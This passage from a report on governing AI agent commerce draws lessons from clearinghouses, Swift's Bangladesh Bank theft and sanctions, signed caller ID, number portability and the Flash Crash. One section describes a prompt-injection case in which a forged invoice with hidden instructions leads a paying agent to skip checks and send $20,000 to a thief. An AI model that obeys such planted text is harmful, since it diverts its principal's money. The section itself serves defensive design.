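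Netting is much less demanding. Once A accepts B's invoice, the invoice is a debt that a clearinghouse can net against others, whatever the work was. The main difficulty is disputes. In the three-firm example, if C contests the 80 it owes A and the clearinghouse removes that debt, A must pay 100 instead of 20. An agent clearinghouse should therefore net only debts that both sides have confirmed.

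### Where clearing could fit

Agents might make many small, similar purchases from one another. Suppose data requests cost one cent each, and firm A's agents make 10,000 requests to firm B, B's make 9,000 to firm C, and C's make 8,000 to A. Netting would reduce these 27,000 charges to a single $20 payment by A. If the firms prepaid or settled daily, so little money would be at risk that they would hardly need a default fund.

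Computing time is a better candidate for a guarantee. Suppose B sells A 1,000 hours on a certain type of chip for next month at $2 an hour. If B fails to deliver and the price has risen to $2.50, the clearinghouse can buy the hours elsewhere for an extra $500 and take the difference from B's margin. This works only if several sellers offer comparable hours and publish their prices.

| What agents trade | Can a clearinghouse net it? | Can it guarantee it? |
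|---|---|---|
| Data requests at a fixed price | Yes | Yes, but prepayment is simpler |
| Reserved computing time | Yes | Yes, if the hours are comparable and have a market price |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, as existing clearinghouses do |
| Market studies and legal drafts | Only after the buyer accepts the invoice | No, because replacements are not comparable |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests starting inside a regulated firm, where approved agents would buy data, pricing or compliance checks from one another. The firm could test metering and netting this way before dealing with outsiders, even though it does not need protection against its own bankruptcy.

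### When many agents fail together

A default fund relies on most members surviving. Shared AI models weaken this assumption, because one flaw can affect many firms on the same day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It adds that when a provider withdraws a model, the risks of many firms that rely on it can change at once.

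Suppose a clearinghouse has 100 members, each of which has paid 10 into the default fund. As in the earlier example, the loss from each default exceeds the defaulter's own margin and contribution by 20.

| | One member makes its own mistake | A flaw hits the model that half the members use |
|---|---|---|
| Members that default | 1 | 50 |
| Loss beyond the defaulters' own money | 20 | 1,000 |
| Clearinghouse's money and survivors' shares | 5 + 990 = 995 | 5 + 500 = 505 |
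| Unpaid loss | 0 | 495 |

The fund can survive 33 such defaults at once, but not 34. If each member had an independent 1% chance of defaulting, 34 simultaneous defaults would be almost impossible. If the 1% is instead the chance of a flaw in the shared model, 50 members can default together. A clearinghouse that assesses members one at a time would put each of those members' risk at 1% in both cases.

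Adding members does not remove this risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically that a shared model leaves a minimum level of risk however many agents use it. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, conclude that monitoring cannot remove this minimum and that institutions have to limit in advance how much they depend on any one model. Their numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how likely such a failure is.

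Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the similarity between models directly. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of the average across *N* models is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance for one model and *ρ* is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With 100 independent models the variance would fall to 0.0002, but with these correlations it stays at about 0.010.

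More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same provider were not significantly more similar than models from different providers. These results come from only 21 pairs of models, but they suggest that a clearinghouse cannot spread its risk just by requiring members to use different providers. It would have to test how similarly their agents behave.

Similar behavior is not always harmful. In simulated markets, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders. But when Ross and colleagues gave every model the same false commentary that the asset was worth 25–30% less, the pricing error in markets with only language models rose to five to seven times the baseline. A clearinghouse would have particular trouble in such a market, because the members it needs to bid on a failed firm's contracts could be making the same mistake.

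### Concentrated risk and the regulators' answer

Critics of central clearing object that it replaces many small risks with one large one. In 2008, SwapClear handled about half of the world's interest rate swaps between banks. If it had failed, almost every large bank would have been affected at once.

Regulators answer that without a clearinghouse the same risks remain, spread across private contracts that nobody can see as a whole. After 2008, the G20 governments therefore agreed that standardized derivatives should go through central counterparties. EU and UK law requires a clearinghouse to track its exposure to each member in near real time and to have regulators validate its margin models. It must also hold enough resources to survive the default of its two largest members in extreme but plausible conditions. Nasdaq's losses show that regulated clearinghouses still make mistakes, but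 its default fund covered the losses and the market kept running.

The two-member test would be too weak for agents that share a model. A clearinghouse could instead treat all members using the same model as one member, which would require them to disclose the models they use. In the example with 100 members, each would have to contribute about 15 instead of 10 to survive a flaw that affects half of them. If 80 members used the same model, the contribution would rise to about 24. Sharing the risk would then save little, because a member could cover its entire loss beyond margin with 30.

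## SWIFT: a shared message network, a theft through it and its use for sanctions

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT, now usually written Swift) only carries messages between banks. Unlike a clearinghouse, it does not hold its members' money and cannot guarantee their trades. Even so, thieves stole $81 million with messages sent through it, and governments have used it to cut off Iranian and Russian banks.

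### How a message moves money

Suppose a bank in Dhaka wants to pay $1 million to a bank in Manila, and both keep dollar accounts at the same bank in New York. The Dhaka bank sends the New York bank a Swift message that gives the amount, date and recipient in fixed fields. Swift carries the message but does not hold or transfer the money. The New York bank verifies the sender, subtracts $1 million from the Dhaka bank's account and adds it to the Manila bank's.

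Swift keeps messages confidential and protects them against alteration (Gex and Vives, *Sanctions against Russia*, 2022). A bank also cannot deny having sent or received a message. Swift gives each bank an identification code and keeps a register of the codes. Swift's *Annual review 2024* reports more than 11,500 connected institutions and an average of 53.3 million messages a day.

Banks founded Swift in 1973 to replace the telex. Its messages use fixed fields, which reduce but do not remove the risk that two banks read the same order differently. Formatting errors and invalid data still delay many cross-border payments, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024). Changing the format is slow even with a central operator. When Swift introduced a richer format for cross-border payments in March 2023, it gave banks until November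 2025 to switch and translated messages between the old and new formats in the meantime.

A2A also gives agents a common message format, but Swift adds rules about who may use the network and how.

| | A2A | Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone who publishes an agent card | Institutions that Swift admits |
| Proof of who sent a message | Depends on what the two firms set up | Built into the network |
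| Content | Largely up to the agents | Fixed fields for amounts, dates and accounts |
| Expulsion | No procedure | Swift removes the bank's code |
| Security of a member's own systems | No common rule | Mandatory controls and a yearly declaration |

If agents signed their messages with ANS certificates, firm B could verify firm A's agent much as one bank verifies another. But a valid signature proves only that someone used A's key, so A may not have intended the order.

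### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In early 2015, about a year before the theft, intruders broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They studied how its staff made transfers and obtained the credentials for sending payment orders.

1. On Thursday, February 4, 2016, the thieves sent 35 orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept dollars. They tried to take $951 million in total, as Fortune (2016) reported.
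2. The New York Fed blocked 30 of the orders and paid five, worth $101 million (ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*). Of this, $81 million went to a bank in the Philippines and $20 million was meant for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka.
3. Bangladesh Bank was closed on Friday and Saturday. Once its staff suspected more than a computer fault, they emailed and faxed New York to stop all unauthorized payments. They also phoned on Saturday and Sunday but reached nobody, because it was now the weekend in New York (Financial Advisor).
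4. On Monday, February 8, the staff got their Swift connection working again, found the false orders and sent stop requests through the network. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Most of the money left the accounts there the next day and disappeared into casinos, which the country's money-laundering law did not cover.

According to The Asian Banker's *Half successful and half failed*, the Sri Lankan payment failed because Deutsche Bank, which was passing it on, returned the order. The New York Fed stopped about $850 million and Deutsche Bank stopped $20 million, leaving a loss of $81 million. The Philippines later returned about $15 million of that.

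US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft in 2018. Investigators in Bangladesh have still not filed their report, and in November 2026 the court postponed the filing for the hundredth time, as bdnews24.com (2026) reported.

### Valid messages from a compromised member

Swift stressed that nobody had compromised its network or core messaging service, and that the frauds had begun in customers' own systems (FF News' *Customer Security Programme Released by Swift*). But banks act on one another's messages, so a break-in at one can still harm others. If each of 11,500 members had a one-in-1,000 chance of a break-in each year, there would be 11 or 12 break-ins a year on average. CU Times (2016) reported a second case at a Vietnamese bank, and Swift told its customers that the attacks belonged to a wider campaign.

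A weak member does less damage on Swift than a weak certificate authority does on the web. The intruder at DigiNotar could issue certificates in Google's name, but the thieves who broke into Bangladesh Bank could send orders only as that bank and spend only its money. An agent network should keep this limit, so that a key stolen from one member can never authorize payments by another.

### What Swift then required of its members

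Swift first urged banks to review their own security. Later in 2016 it created the Customer Security Programme, which made certain controls mandatory. Members must declare each year whether they meet these controls, and new members must do so before they can send messages. Since 2021, an assessor from outside the member's security team has also had to confirm the declaration. Other banks can ask to see the result, and Swift can report members that miss the annual deadline to their supervisors.

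Members with valid declarations for 2024 sent over 99% of Swift's traffic. The National Bank of Belgium wrote in its 2024 report that, since the start of 2021, Swift had received no reports of customer incidents involving fraudulent messages. An earlier Swift study found that the typical attempted theft had fallen from more than $10 million per transaction to between $250,000 and $2 million (FF News' *SWIFT report gives new insights into cyber threats*).

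The smaller amounts are weak evidence, because thieves may have chosen sums that attract less attention. The absence of reported incidents is stronger evidence, although banks may not notice or admit every theft. Deloitte found that 80% of large institutions failed their first assessment in 2025. Deloitte sells such assessments, and a failed one does not mean that thieves got in. Still, the figure suggests that Swift was right not to rely on members' word. Members' own staff carried out about half of the independent assessments in 2023 and may have been lenient.

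### When hidden instructions mislead an agent

As in the running-shoe example, an attacker can misdirect an agent with hidden text, without breaking in. Suppose A owes B $20,000 for servers, and A's agent reads a forged notice that B has a new bank account. The notice contains hidden instructions to skip the usual checks, and the agent signs a payment to that account with A's genuine key.

A network can make such a payment less likely or easier to undo, but each measure has gaps.

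| Measure | How it could help A | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for members | A's software refuses to pay a new account until a person confirms it | The person approves without checking |
| Anomaly checks | The network flags the first payment to this account | The thief imitates A's normal payments |
| Delay | A has time to notice and object | Nobody at A reads the alert |
| Recall | The receiving bank returns money still in the account | The thief has already withdrawn it |

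Swift offers its members anomaly checks that compare payments with patterns in past traffic, and more than 1,000 customers use them. False alarms limit how strict these checks can be. If a check wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of Swift's messages, staff would review more than 5,000 false alarms a day. Agents may make far more payments, mostly small ones, so a network for them should concentrate its checks on large payments to new recipients.

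A fixed delay can also be too short. If the New York Fed had held the five payments for 24 hours, the hold would have ended on Friday, while Bangladesh Bank was closed. A hold until both banks had been open for a full working day would have lasted through Monday, when the staff found the false orders. Agents trade at night and on weekends, so a firm that relies on delays needs someone on call or should limit its agent's large payments to working hours.

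The network carries the order but not the text that misled the agent, so its operator cannot tell whether A wanted the payment. But in this example, B would have exposed the forgery before any money moved if A's software had been required to confirm new account details with B through a contact it already had.

### The US Treasury's access to payment data

To check for anomalies, an operator must see and store information about payments, and governments may then demand that information. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury ordered Swift to hand over data for tracing terrorists' money. Swift kept copies of messages at a center in the United States, so the Treasury could also demand data on payments between Europeans (Council of the European Union's *Processing and protection of personal data subpoenaed by the Treasury Department* (2007)).

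The public first learned of the program from newspapers in 2006. The Treasury then gave the EU written assurances about how it would use the data. In January 2010 Swift changed where it stored messages, and much of the data stayed in Europe, beyond the reach of a US order. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement to restore US access. A second, which took effect in August 2010, requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each US request.

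The US Treasury (2019) credits the program with making the United States and its allies safer, and the European Commission (2010) wrote that the program had produced significant intelligence for EU countries. Outsiders cannot easily test these claims because the cases are largely secret. But payment records can show who finances whom, which is a good reason to allow targeted requests under independent control, though not to allow nearly five years of secret access to data about people who had no chance to object.

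An agent network could expose more than Swift did, because negotiations also reveal what a firm wants and how much it would pay. The operator should delete this information as soon as it is no longer needed to settle disputes or check for fraud.

### Cutting off Iranian and Russian banks

Governments have also used Swift to cut banks off from international payment messaging. In March 2012 the EU prohibited Swift from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions, which aimed to stop Iran's nuclear program. About 30 banks lost access, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Swift (2012) called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". The EU lifted the ban in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran.

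Gex and Vives explain that Swift's neutrality rule bars it from imposing sanctions on its own initiative. It may suspend a customer only for technical or security reasons, to comply with the law, or because the customer broke its contract. Yet in November 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear deal and restored its own sanctions, Swift again suspended several Iranian banks. It did so under US pressure, even though the EU, where Swift is based, still supported the deal and had a law forbidding European companies to comply with those sanctions.

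After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered Swift on March 2, 2022 to exclude seven Russian banks. Swift excluded them on March 12 by removing their codes from its register, and excluded three Belarusian banks on March 20. The EU at first spared the banks that handled energy payments. Some European governments had resisted a ban because they depended on Russian energy (LeapRate).

### The alternatives that states built

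Russia began building its own message system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed cutting the country off from SWIFT. In 2015 China launched CIPS, which also settles payments in yuan. European governments set up a channel called INSTEX in 2019 to keep trading with Iran, but it completed only one known transaction before they closed it in 2023.

SPFS and CIPS lack Swift's reach, and DLA Piper (2022) pointed to problems with cost, speed and compatibility. A bank gains little from a second network until its partners abroad join too, which may expose them to sanctions. In 2024 the EU barred European firms operating outside Russia from connecting to SPFS. The alternatives can still be valuable as insurance, even if few banks use them daily.

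### Whether governments should use the network this way

Supporters of exclusion see it as a strong measure short of war. It takes effect within days and makes a bank's foreign business slow and expensive, whatever currency the bank uses. A network that served everyone would also carry payments for weapons. The FDD (2012), a US think tank, welcomed Iran's exclusion as the first time a country had been cut off.

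Critics answer that exclusion also hurts people who have no say in their government's policy, such as families waiting for money from relatives abroad. They add that it gives other states a reason to leave the shared network, which makes payments harder for everyone and future sanctions weaker. Research commissioned by Swift puts the cost of a fragmented financial system at almost 6% of world output by 2030 in the worst case. Swift has an interest in such warnings because it would lose business if banks left.

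The effect of exclusion is hard to measure because governments combine it with other measures. The 2022 package, for example, also included sanctions against Russia's central bank (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022, *Russia's war on Ukraine*). The case for exclusion is strongest when many governments openly agree on it and state what would end it. The 2012 Iranian ban came close to this, and the EU lifted it after Iran met the deal's conditions. The 2018 suspension had much less international support.

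### Why owners and central banks could not prevent it

Swift's governance makes it hard for a single company to capture the network. Its members own it, and each country's shares and board seats depend on how much it uses the network. Swift recalculates the shares every three years. A few banks therefore cannot easily write the rules in their own favor, and no outside investor can raise fees for profit. But large users have the most influence, and only 2,335 of about 11,800 users were shareholders at the end of 2023.

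The central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, have jointly overseen Swift since the late 1990s, and the National Bank of Belgium leads this work. Versluys (2025), an IT risk analyst at that bank, explains that the central banks long relied on persuasion. A Belgian law that came into force in 2026 adds enforceable duties, including rules on independent directors and conflicts of interest.

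Swift's ownership and oversight don't protect it from governments. Its owners can choose its technology and prices, but as a Belgian company it has to obey EU law. The overseers' main task is to keep the network secure and running, and most of them come from countries that impose the sanctions. Swift's 2024 review lists the central banks of Russia and China as members of a wider oversight forum, but that forum is for sharing information and gives them no veto.

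The operator of a large agent registry would be in the same position as Swift. A government that controlled the registry could shut a country's agents out of every shop that relied on it, whereas Amazon could keep Perplexity's agent out of only its own shop. A registry could also revoke thousands of credentials in minutes, far less time than the ten days' notice that Swift's Russian customers had.

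Several registries in different jurisdictions, each recognizing the others' entries, would make this harder. Firms could also store the keys of regular partners, so that they could keep dealing directly with a partner that a registry removed for political reasons. However, an expelled fraudster could use both safeguards too. Registries should therefore publish whether they removed an agent for fraud or on a government's order, so that firms elsewhere can respect removals for fraud without automatically enforcing those ordered by a government.

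## Telephone networks: signed caller ID and the number portability database

Banks on Swift can see which bank sent a message, but people answering the phone long had no such assurance, because a fraudster could make any number appear on their screen, including their own bank's. US phone companies now sign the numbers on outgoing calls, so the receiving company can see who vouches for each one. They also share a database that lets customers keep their number when they change companies. Agent identities would raise the same problems, because providers could vouch for agents carelessly or keep customers from leaving.

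### Why caller ID could be faked

The caller's side supplies the number shown as caller ID. When a few large carriers ran the network, they could mostly trust the numbers they received from one another. Businesses also had a legitimate reason to set the number themselves, for example to show their main line on calls from any desk. Internet calling then let almost anyone place calls with cheap software and enter any number, which the carriers along the route passed on unchecked.

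### How a carrier signs a call

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for signing caller ID. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, describes how it works. Suppose firm A calls firm B:

1. A's carrier decides how much it knows about A and about A's right to use the number.
2. It signs a short record containing the number and one of three levels of confidence, and attaches the record to the call.
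3. Any carriers in between pass the record along.
4. B's carrier uses the public key of A's carrier to check the signature. It can then use the result to help decide whether to deliver the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

The levels mean the following:

- **A:** the carrier knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use this number.
- **B:** the carrier knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number.
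- **C:** the carrier has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

The signature identifies the caller's carrier, not the caller. Even a correct A-level signature doesn't rule out fraud, since a fraudster can rent a number and use it legitimately until someone complains.

### Who may sign

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the policy. It chooses a policy administrator, currently the company iconectiv, which admits carriers and approves the certificate authorities. There were 11 approved authorities in April 2026.

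To join, a carrier needs a company code, a revenue report on file with the FCC and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers describe how they prevent illegal calls. The administrator then issues a token that the carrier exchanges for signing certificates. The certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its token will eventually be unable to sign calls.

These checks depend on government records. According to STI-GA (2026), the administrator could not consult the FCC's databases during the long federal shutdown of 2025 and had to stop admitting carriers. An agent registry that relies on company registers would need a plan for times when those registers are unavailable.

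### Deadlines and results

The TRACED Act of 2019 led the FCC to require signing on internet-based phone networks by June 30, 2021, with extra time for some carriers. The FCC later extended the requirement to carriers that bring in foreign calls and to others in the middle of the route. Since September 18, 2025, every carrier required to sign has had to choose the level itself and use its own certificate (Federal Register, 2025). More than 550 carriers joined the system that year, bringing the total to over 1,900.

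TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company has recorded. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures cover calls that its customers received from other carriers.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Robocalls per 10,000 calls of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
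| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. A call signed at level A is about one fifth as likely to be a robocall as one signed at level C, so the level helps somewhat in identifying robocalls. But A-level calls are so common that they still account for about 39% of the signed robocalls in the table. The ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed.

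Other data submitted to the FCC look worse. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, reported that 48% of illegal calls carried level A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B. Level A on such a call is false, but level B can be truthful because a carrier that assigns it makes no claim about the number.

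Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell from about 3.4 million in fiscal 2021 to 1.1 million in fiscal 2024. The number of calls has not fallen in the same way. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a monthly figure close to YouMail's average for 2021, although its count includes legal calls such as appointment reminders. Better blocking may explain some of the drop in complaints, but people may also be ignoring unknown callers or no longer bothering to complain. The figures don't show how much signing contributed.

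### Where signatures disappear or mean little

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. If one carrier on the route uses older equipment, the signature is usually lost. This happens less often between large carriers. TNS, a company that analyzes calls for carriers, found that 84% of traffic between the largest ones was signed and verified in the first half of 2025 (TNS, 2025). TransNexus suspects that some carriers send calls over old lines to hide that they signed them (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*).

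In April 2025, the FCC proposed closing this gap within two years. Carriers would either include the information in the older signaling or send it separately over the internet, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Measures to Close the Non-IP Caller ID* (2025).

Carriers also sign calls for customers they know little about. Firm A might get its number from one carrier and place its calls through a cheaper one, which has no record of A's right to the number. Or A might buy its service from a reseller, in which case the carrier knows only the reseller. In 2024 Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 robocalls at level A, though they used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice and a faked number. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer could use the numbers. It settled with the FCC for $1 million.

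Calls from abroad usually get level C, because the US carrier that receives them has no relationship with the caller. An honest foreign business therefore gets the same level as a foreign fraudster. STI-GA plans to recognize other countries' signing systems after reviewing their policies and having an outside agency check the people behind them. This would let a US carrier rely on a foreign carrier's signature, but it would make the US system depend on how strictly other countries punish false signatures.

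### The penalty for careless vouching

Carriers earn money from the calls they carry, so they lose income when they refuse a suspicious customer. STI-GA can revoke a careless carrier's token, but it has rarely punished carriers for false signatures. In 2025 the administrator revoked 99 tokens over unpaid fees and 99 over missing revenue data, and later restored 60 of them. According to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason. The FCC also doesn't know of any certificate authority that STI-GA has suspended or removed.

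STI-GA has reason to be careful about revoking tokens. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries from the Robocall Mitigation Database. STI-GA and the administrator found 52 carriers whose tokens might have to be revoked, but only seven faced revocation by the end of 2025. Some of the others had a second valid entry or quickly corrected the first, so revoking their tokens immediately would have hurt honest customers.

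Still, a few carriers cause much of the harm. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed. Regulators can act against such carriers, but slowly. The FCC warned Belthrough about suspected illegal calls in September 2025 and ordered its removal in March 2026, after the company failed to respond meaningfully and kept sending them (tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026)). In October, the FCC ordered other carriers to block Digital Solutions (Keith's *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (2026)).

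Many of the stricter measures are still proposals.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Each carrier chooses the level and signs with its own certificate | In force since September 2025 |
| Internet phone companies make more certifications to get numbers directly | In effect since March 2026, with one reporting duty delayed |
| Phones show verified names and mark foreign calls | Proposed October 2025 |
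| Carriers check customers' identities more strictly | Proposed spring 2026 |
| Carriers vet the carriers they accept calls from, and STI-GA vets token holders | Proposed May 2026 |
| A scorecard rates carriers on robocalls | Proposed September 2026 |
| China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom lose direct access to US numbers | FCC vote on November 19, 2026 |

*FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes the November vote as part of a crackdown on both robocalls and Chinese cyber espionage. Control over access to numbers thus serves both fraud prevention and foreign policy, as control over access to the network does at Swift.

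The May proposal would require STI-GA to investigate applicants' owners and finances and to remove violators permanently. The FCC also asks whether ten business days are enough for STI-GA to review evidence and act. Carriers would have to refuse service to other carriers that are likely to send illegal calls. A large carrier could misuse this duty to cut off a competitor, so the FCC proposes that each refusal be "objectively reasonable" and that the refused carrier receive the reasons.

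Stricter checks also reduce privacy. The customer rules could require a name, address, government identification number and alternate phone number. Bode (2026) reports that sixteen groups objected, and argues that the plan would help government surveillance. Some people have good reasons to want an anonymous phone, such as hiding from a violent partner. The FCC could apply the strictest checks to customers who place thousands of calls a day, since an ordinary phone is of little use for mass robocalling.

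### Three levels for agents

The issuer of an agent's credential could use similar levels to state what it knows about the agent's principal, for example when A's agent wants to buy servers from B.

| Level | What the issuer has verified | What B might allow |
|---|---|---|
| A | Firm A's identity and the agent's mandate to buy servers | Orders within the mandate |
| B | Firm A's identity, but not the mandate | Orders that A confirms separately |
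| C | Only which platform the request came from | Price requests |

Levels let B deal cautiously with agents it would otherwise have to refuse. However, the issuer chooses the level and the principal usually pays the issuer, so issuers could give level A too freely, as carriers have. Stating the facts, such as "Company registration checked on March 3, mandate not seen", would be more reliable than giving a letter because facts are easier to verify and harder to exaggerate.

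An issuer also needs a financial reason to check applicants. Suppose a check costs $60 and would expose every fraudster, and one in 50 unchecked applicants is a fraudster. Skipping the checks saves the issuer 50 × $60 = $3,000 for each fraudster it lets through, so it will check only if each fraudster costs it more than $3,000. If victims can trace only half of the frauds to the issuer, the penalty for each traced fraud must be twice as high, as with an evaluator's bond.

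Agents face gaps similar to the phone system's. A platform may resell agents to customers the issuer has never met, in which case the platform should pass on whatever its customer proved. A request may also pass through a system that drops the credential, so B should treat any request without one as level C.

### How customers keep their number

Carriers receive numbers in blocks, and the first digits of a number used to show which carrier served it. Customers who changed carriers lost their number, which discouraged switching. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 therefore required local phone companies to let customers keep their numbers. Mobile carriers had to do the same from November 2003.

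Suppose a customer, A, moves from carrier X to carrier Y and keeps the same phone number. Y sends A's account details to X, which confirms that they match its records. A central database then replaces X's routing code with Y's and sends the change to other carriers. When B calls A, B's carrier looks up the number in its copy of the database and sends the call to Y. A simple move must take no more than one business day, and X cannot use A's unpaid bills as a reason to refuse it.

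One company runs the number portability database for the whole country. If a carrier owned that company, it could delay customers' moves to competitors or use the data to see which customers were leaving. The FCC's neutrality rules for numbering administrators therefore exclude any company affiliated with a carrier, and a carrier's stake of 10% or more generally counts as affiliation. An administrator also may not get most of its revenue from a single carrier or be under undue influence from anyone with a stake in its decisions.

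The 1996 law requires all carriers to share the cost on a competitively neutral basis, and the FCC divides it according to their revenue from customers. Charging a carrier for each customer who switches to it would put newcomers at a disadvantage, because they win most of their customers from other carriers.

STIR/SHAKEN has similar funding. The smallest carriers pay $450 for 2026, the largest pay $97,500, and the rest pay in proportion to revenue. A carrier with $100 million in relevant revenue pays about $2,700. STI-GA's neutrality policy covers conflicts between the administrator and the companies it oversees, but the FCC notes that no such policy covers a certificate authority that issues certificates to a carrier under the same ownership.

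### Replacing Neustar

Neustar, the longtime operator of the portability database, began as a unit of the defense company Lockheed Martin. Lockheed sold the unit in 1999 because it planned to buy a satellite communications company and would then have owned a carrier. By 2015 the database cost carriers nearly $500 million a year and provided about half of Neustar's revenue.

When the contract came up for bidding in 2013, Telcordia, which now operates as iconectiv, offered to do the work for less than $1 billion over seven years. This was under $143 million a year, less than a third of what Neustar charged in 2015. Neustar objected that iconectiv could not be neutral because its owner, the Swedish company Ericsson, sold equipment and services to carriers. It also warned that changing operators could disrupt service, a fear some small carriers shared.

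The FCC approved iconectiv in March 2015, on the condition that Ericsson transfer its voting control of the company to a trust. Neustar sued and lost in a federal appeals court in May 2017. iconectiv took over region by region and finished in May 2018.

An incumbent can therefore be replaced, but replacing Neustar took five years from the start of bidding. Each year of delay cost carriers about $350 million in lost savings and was profitable for Neustar. The carriers succeeded because the contract had an end date, they could see how much they would save, and the FCC had the authority to approve a replacement. Nobody trying to replace a private agent registry would have these advantages unless its founding rules provided them. Such a registry should have a fixed term, a published technical interface and a duty to hand over its data.

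Changing the operator does not necessarily spread power more widely, because iconectiv now runs both the portability database and admission to STIR/SHAKEN. Ericsson's 2025 sale of the company shows why a registry should be tested for neutrality again whenever its owner changes.

### What an agent could take to a new provider

Suppose firm A wants to move its buying agent from one provider to another. The agent's identity is easiest to move if A owns the domain in the agent's name. If the old provider owns the domain, a shared database could link a permanent identifier to whichever provider currently runs the agent, much as the phone database links a number to a carrier.

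A record of conduct is harder to move because it may not predict how the new agent will behave. A's history of paying its bills is still evidence about A, but a record of accurate orders may mostly reflect the old provider's model. The database could therefore attach payment history to the principal and work quality to the particular agent version. Customers could leave commercial reputation services more easily if those services had to export both records in a common format.

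Copying a mandate to a new agent can lead to overspending. Suppose A's old agent has spent $12,000 of its $20,000 budget. If the new agent receives the original mandate while the old agent is still active, the two could spend another $28,000 between them. A should instead revoke the old mandate and sign a new one for the remaining $8,000, after both providers have confirmed that no orders are pending.

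### Hijacked numbers

The ability to move a number also lets thieves steal it. In port-out fraud, a thief poses as the customer and moves the number to an account with another carrier. In a SIM swap, the thief persuades the existing carrier to move the number to a new SIM card. The thief then receives the victim's calls and text messages, including codes for resetting passwords. In January 2024 a hacker used a SIM swap to take over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X and post false news about Bitcoin funds.

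The FBI received 1,611 complaints about SIM swaps in 2021, with losses of about $68 million, and 982 in 2024, with losses of about $26 million. SIM swaps would exist without portability, so these figures do not measure the harm portability causes. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules that require mobile carriers to verify customers securely before a SIM swap or a transfer to another carrier, notify them of requests and offer a free account lock. It later postponed the compliance date.

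A hijacked agent identity could be worth more than a hijacked phone number because it may come with a good reputation and permission to spend. The new provider should therefore confirm a move with the principal through a contact that was on file before the move was requested. Spending permissions should stay suspended until the principal signs new ones, even if the agent can still answer messages.

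The old provider could use such checks to hold on to a customer. The rules for phone numbers are a good model for limiting this. They let the old provider verify who is asking, but it must meet a deadline and cannot refuse because of an unpaid bill.

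## Stock market circuit breakers and common rules for populations of agents

Signed caller ID deals with one caller at a time, but harm can also come from many agents acting at once, even if each has a verified owner and a valid mandate. Stock exchanges have faced this problem since computer programs took over much of the trading. They responded with common rules that slow or stop all traders together, and a marketplace for AI agents could adopt similar rules.

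### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by as much as 9% and then rebounded. The worst of the fall lasted only a few minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
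2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them again. In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, because they were largely passing the same contracts back and forth.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the futures fell more than 5%.
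4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading because the sudden price moves might have been data errors. That left few offers to buy or sell except placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. In more than 20,000 trades, the price differed by at least 60% from its level moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, as the London Metal Exchange did with its nickel trades in 2022.

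Each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. Selling in proportion to volume usually avoids disturbing the price, and a trader with doubtful data has good reason to stop. But if traders raise the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 by trading the same contracts back and forth, a rule to sell 9% of volume raises the fund's sales from 900 a minute to 9,000, although there are no new buyers.

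### The rules that followed

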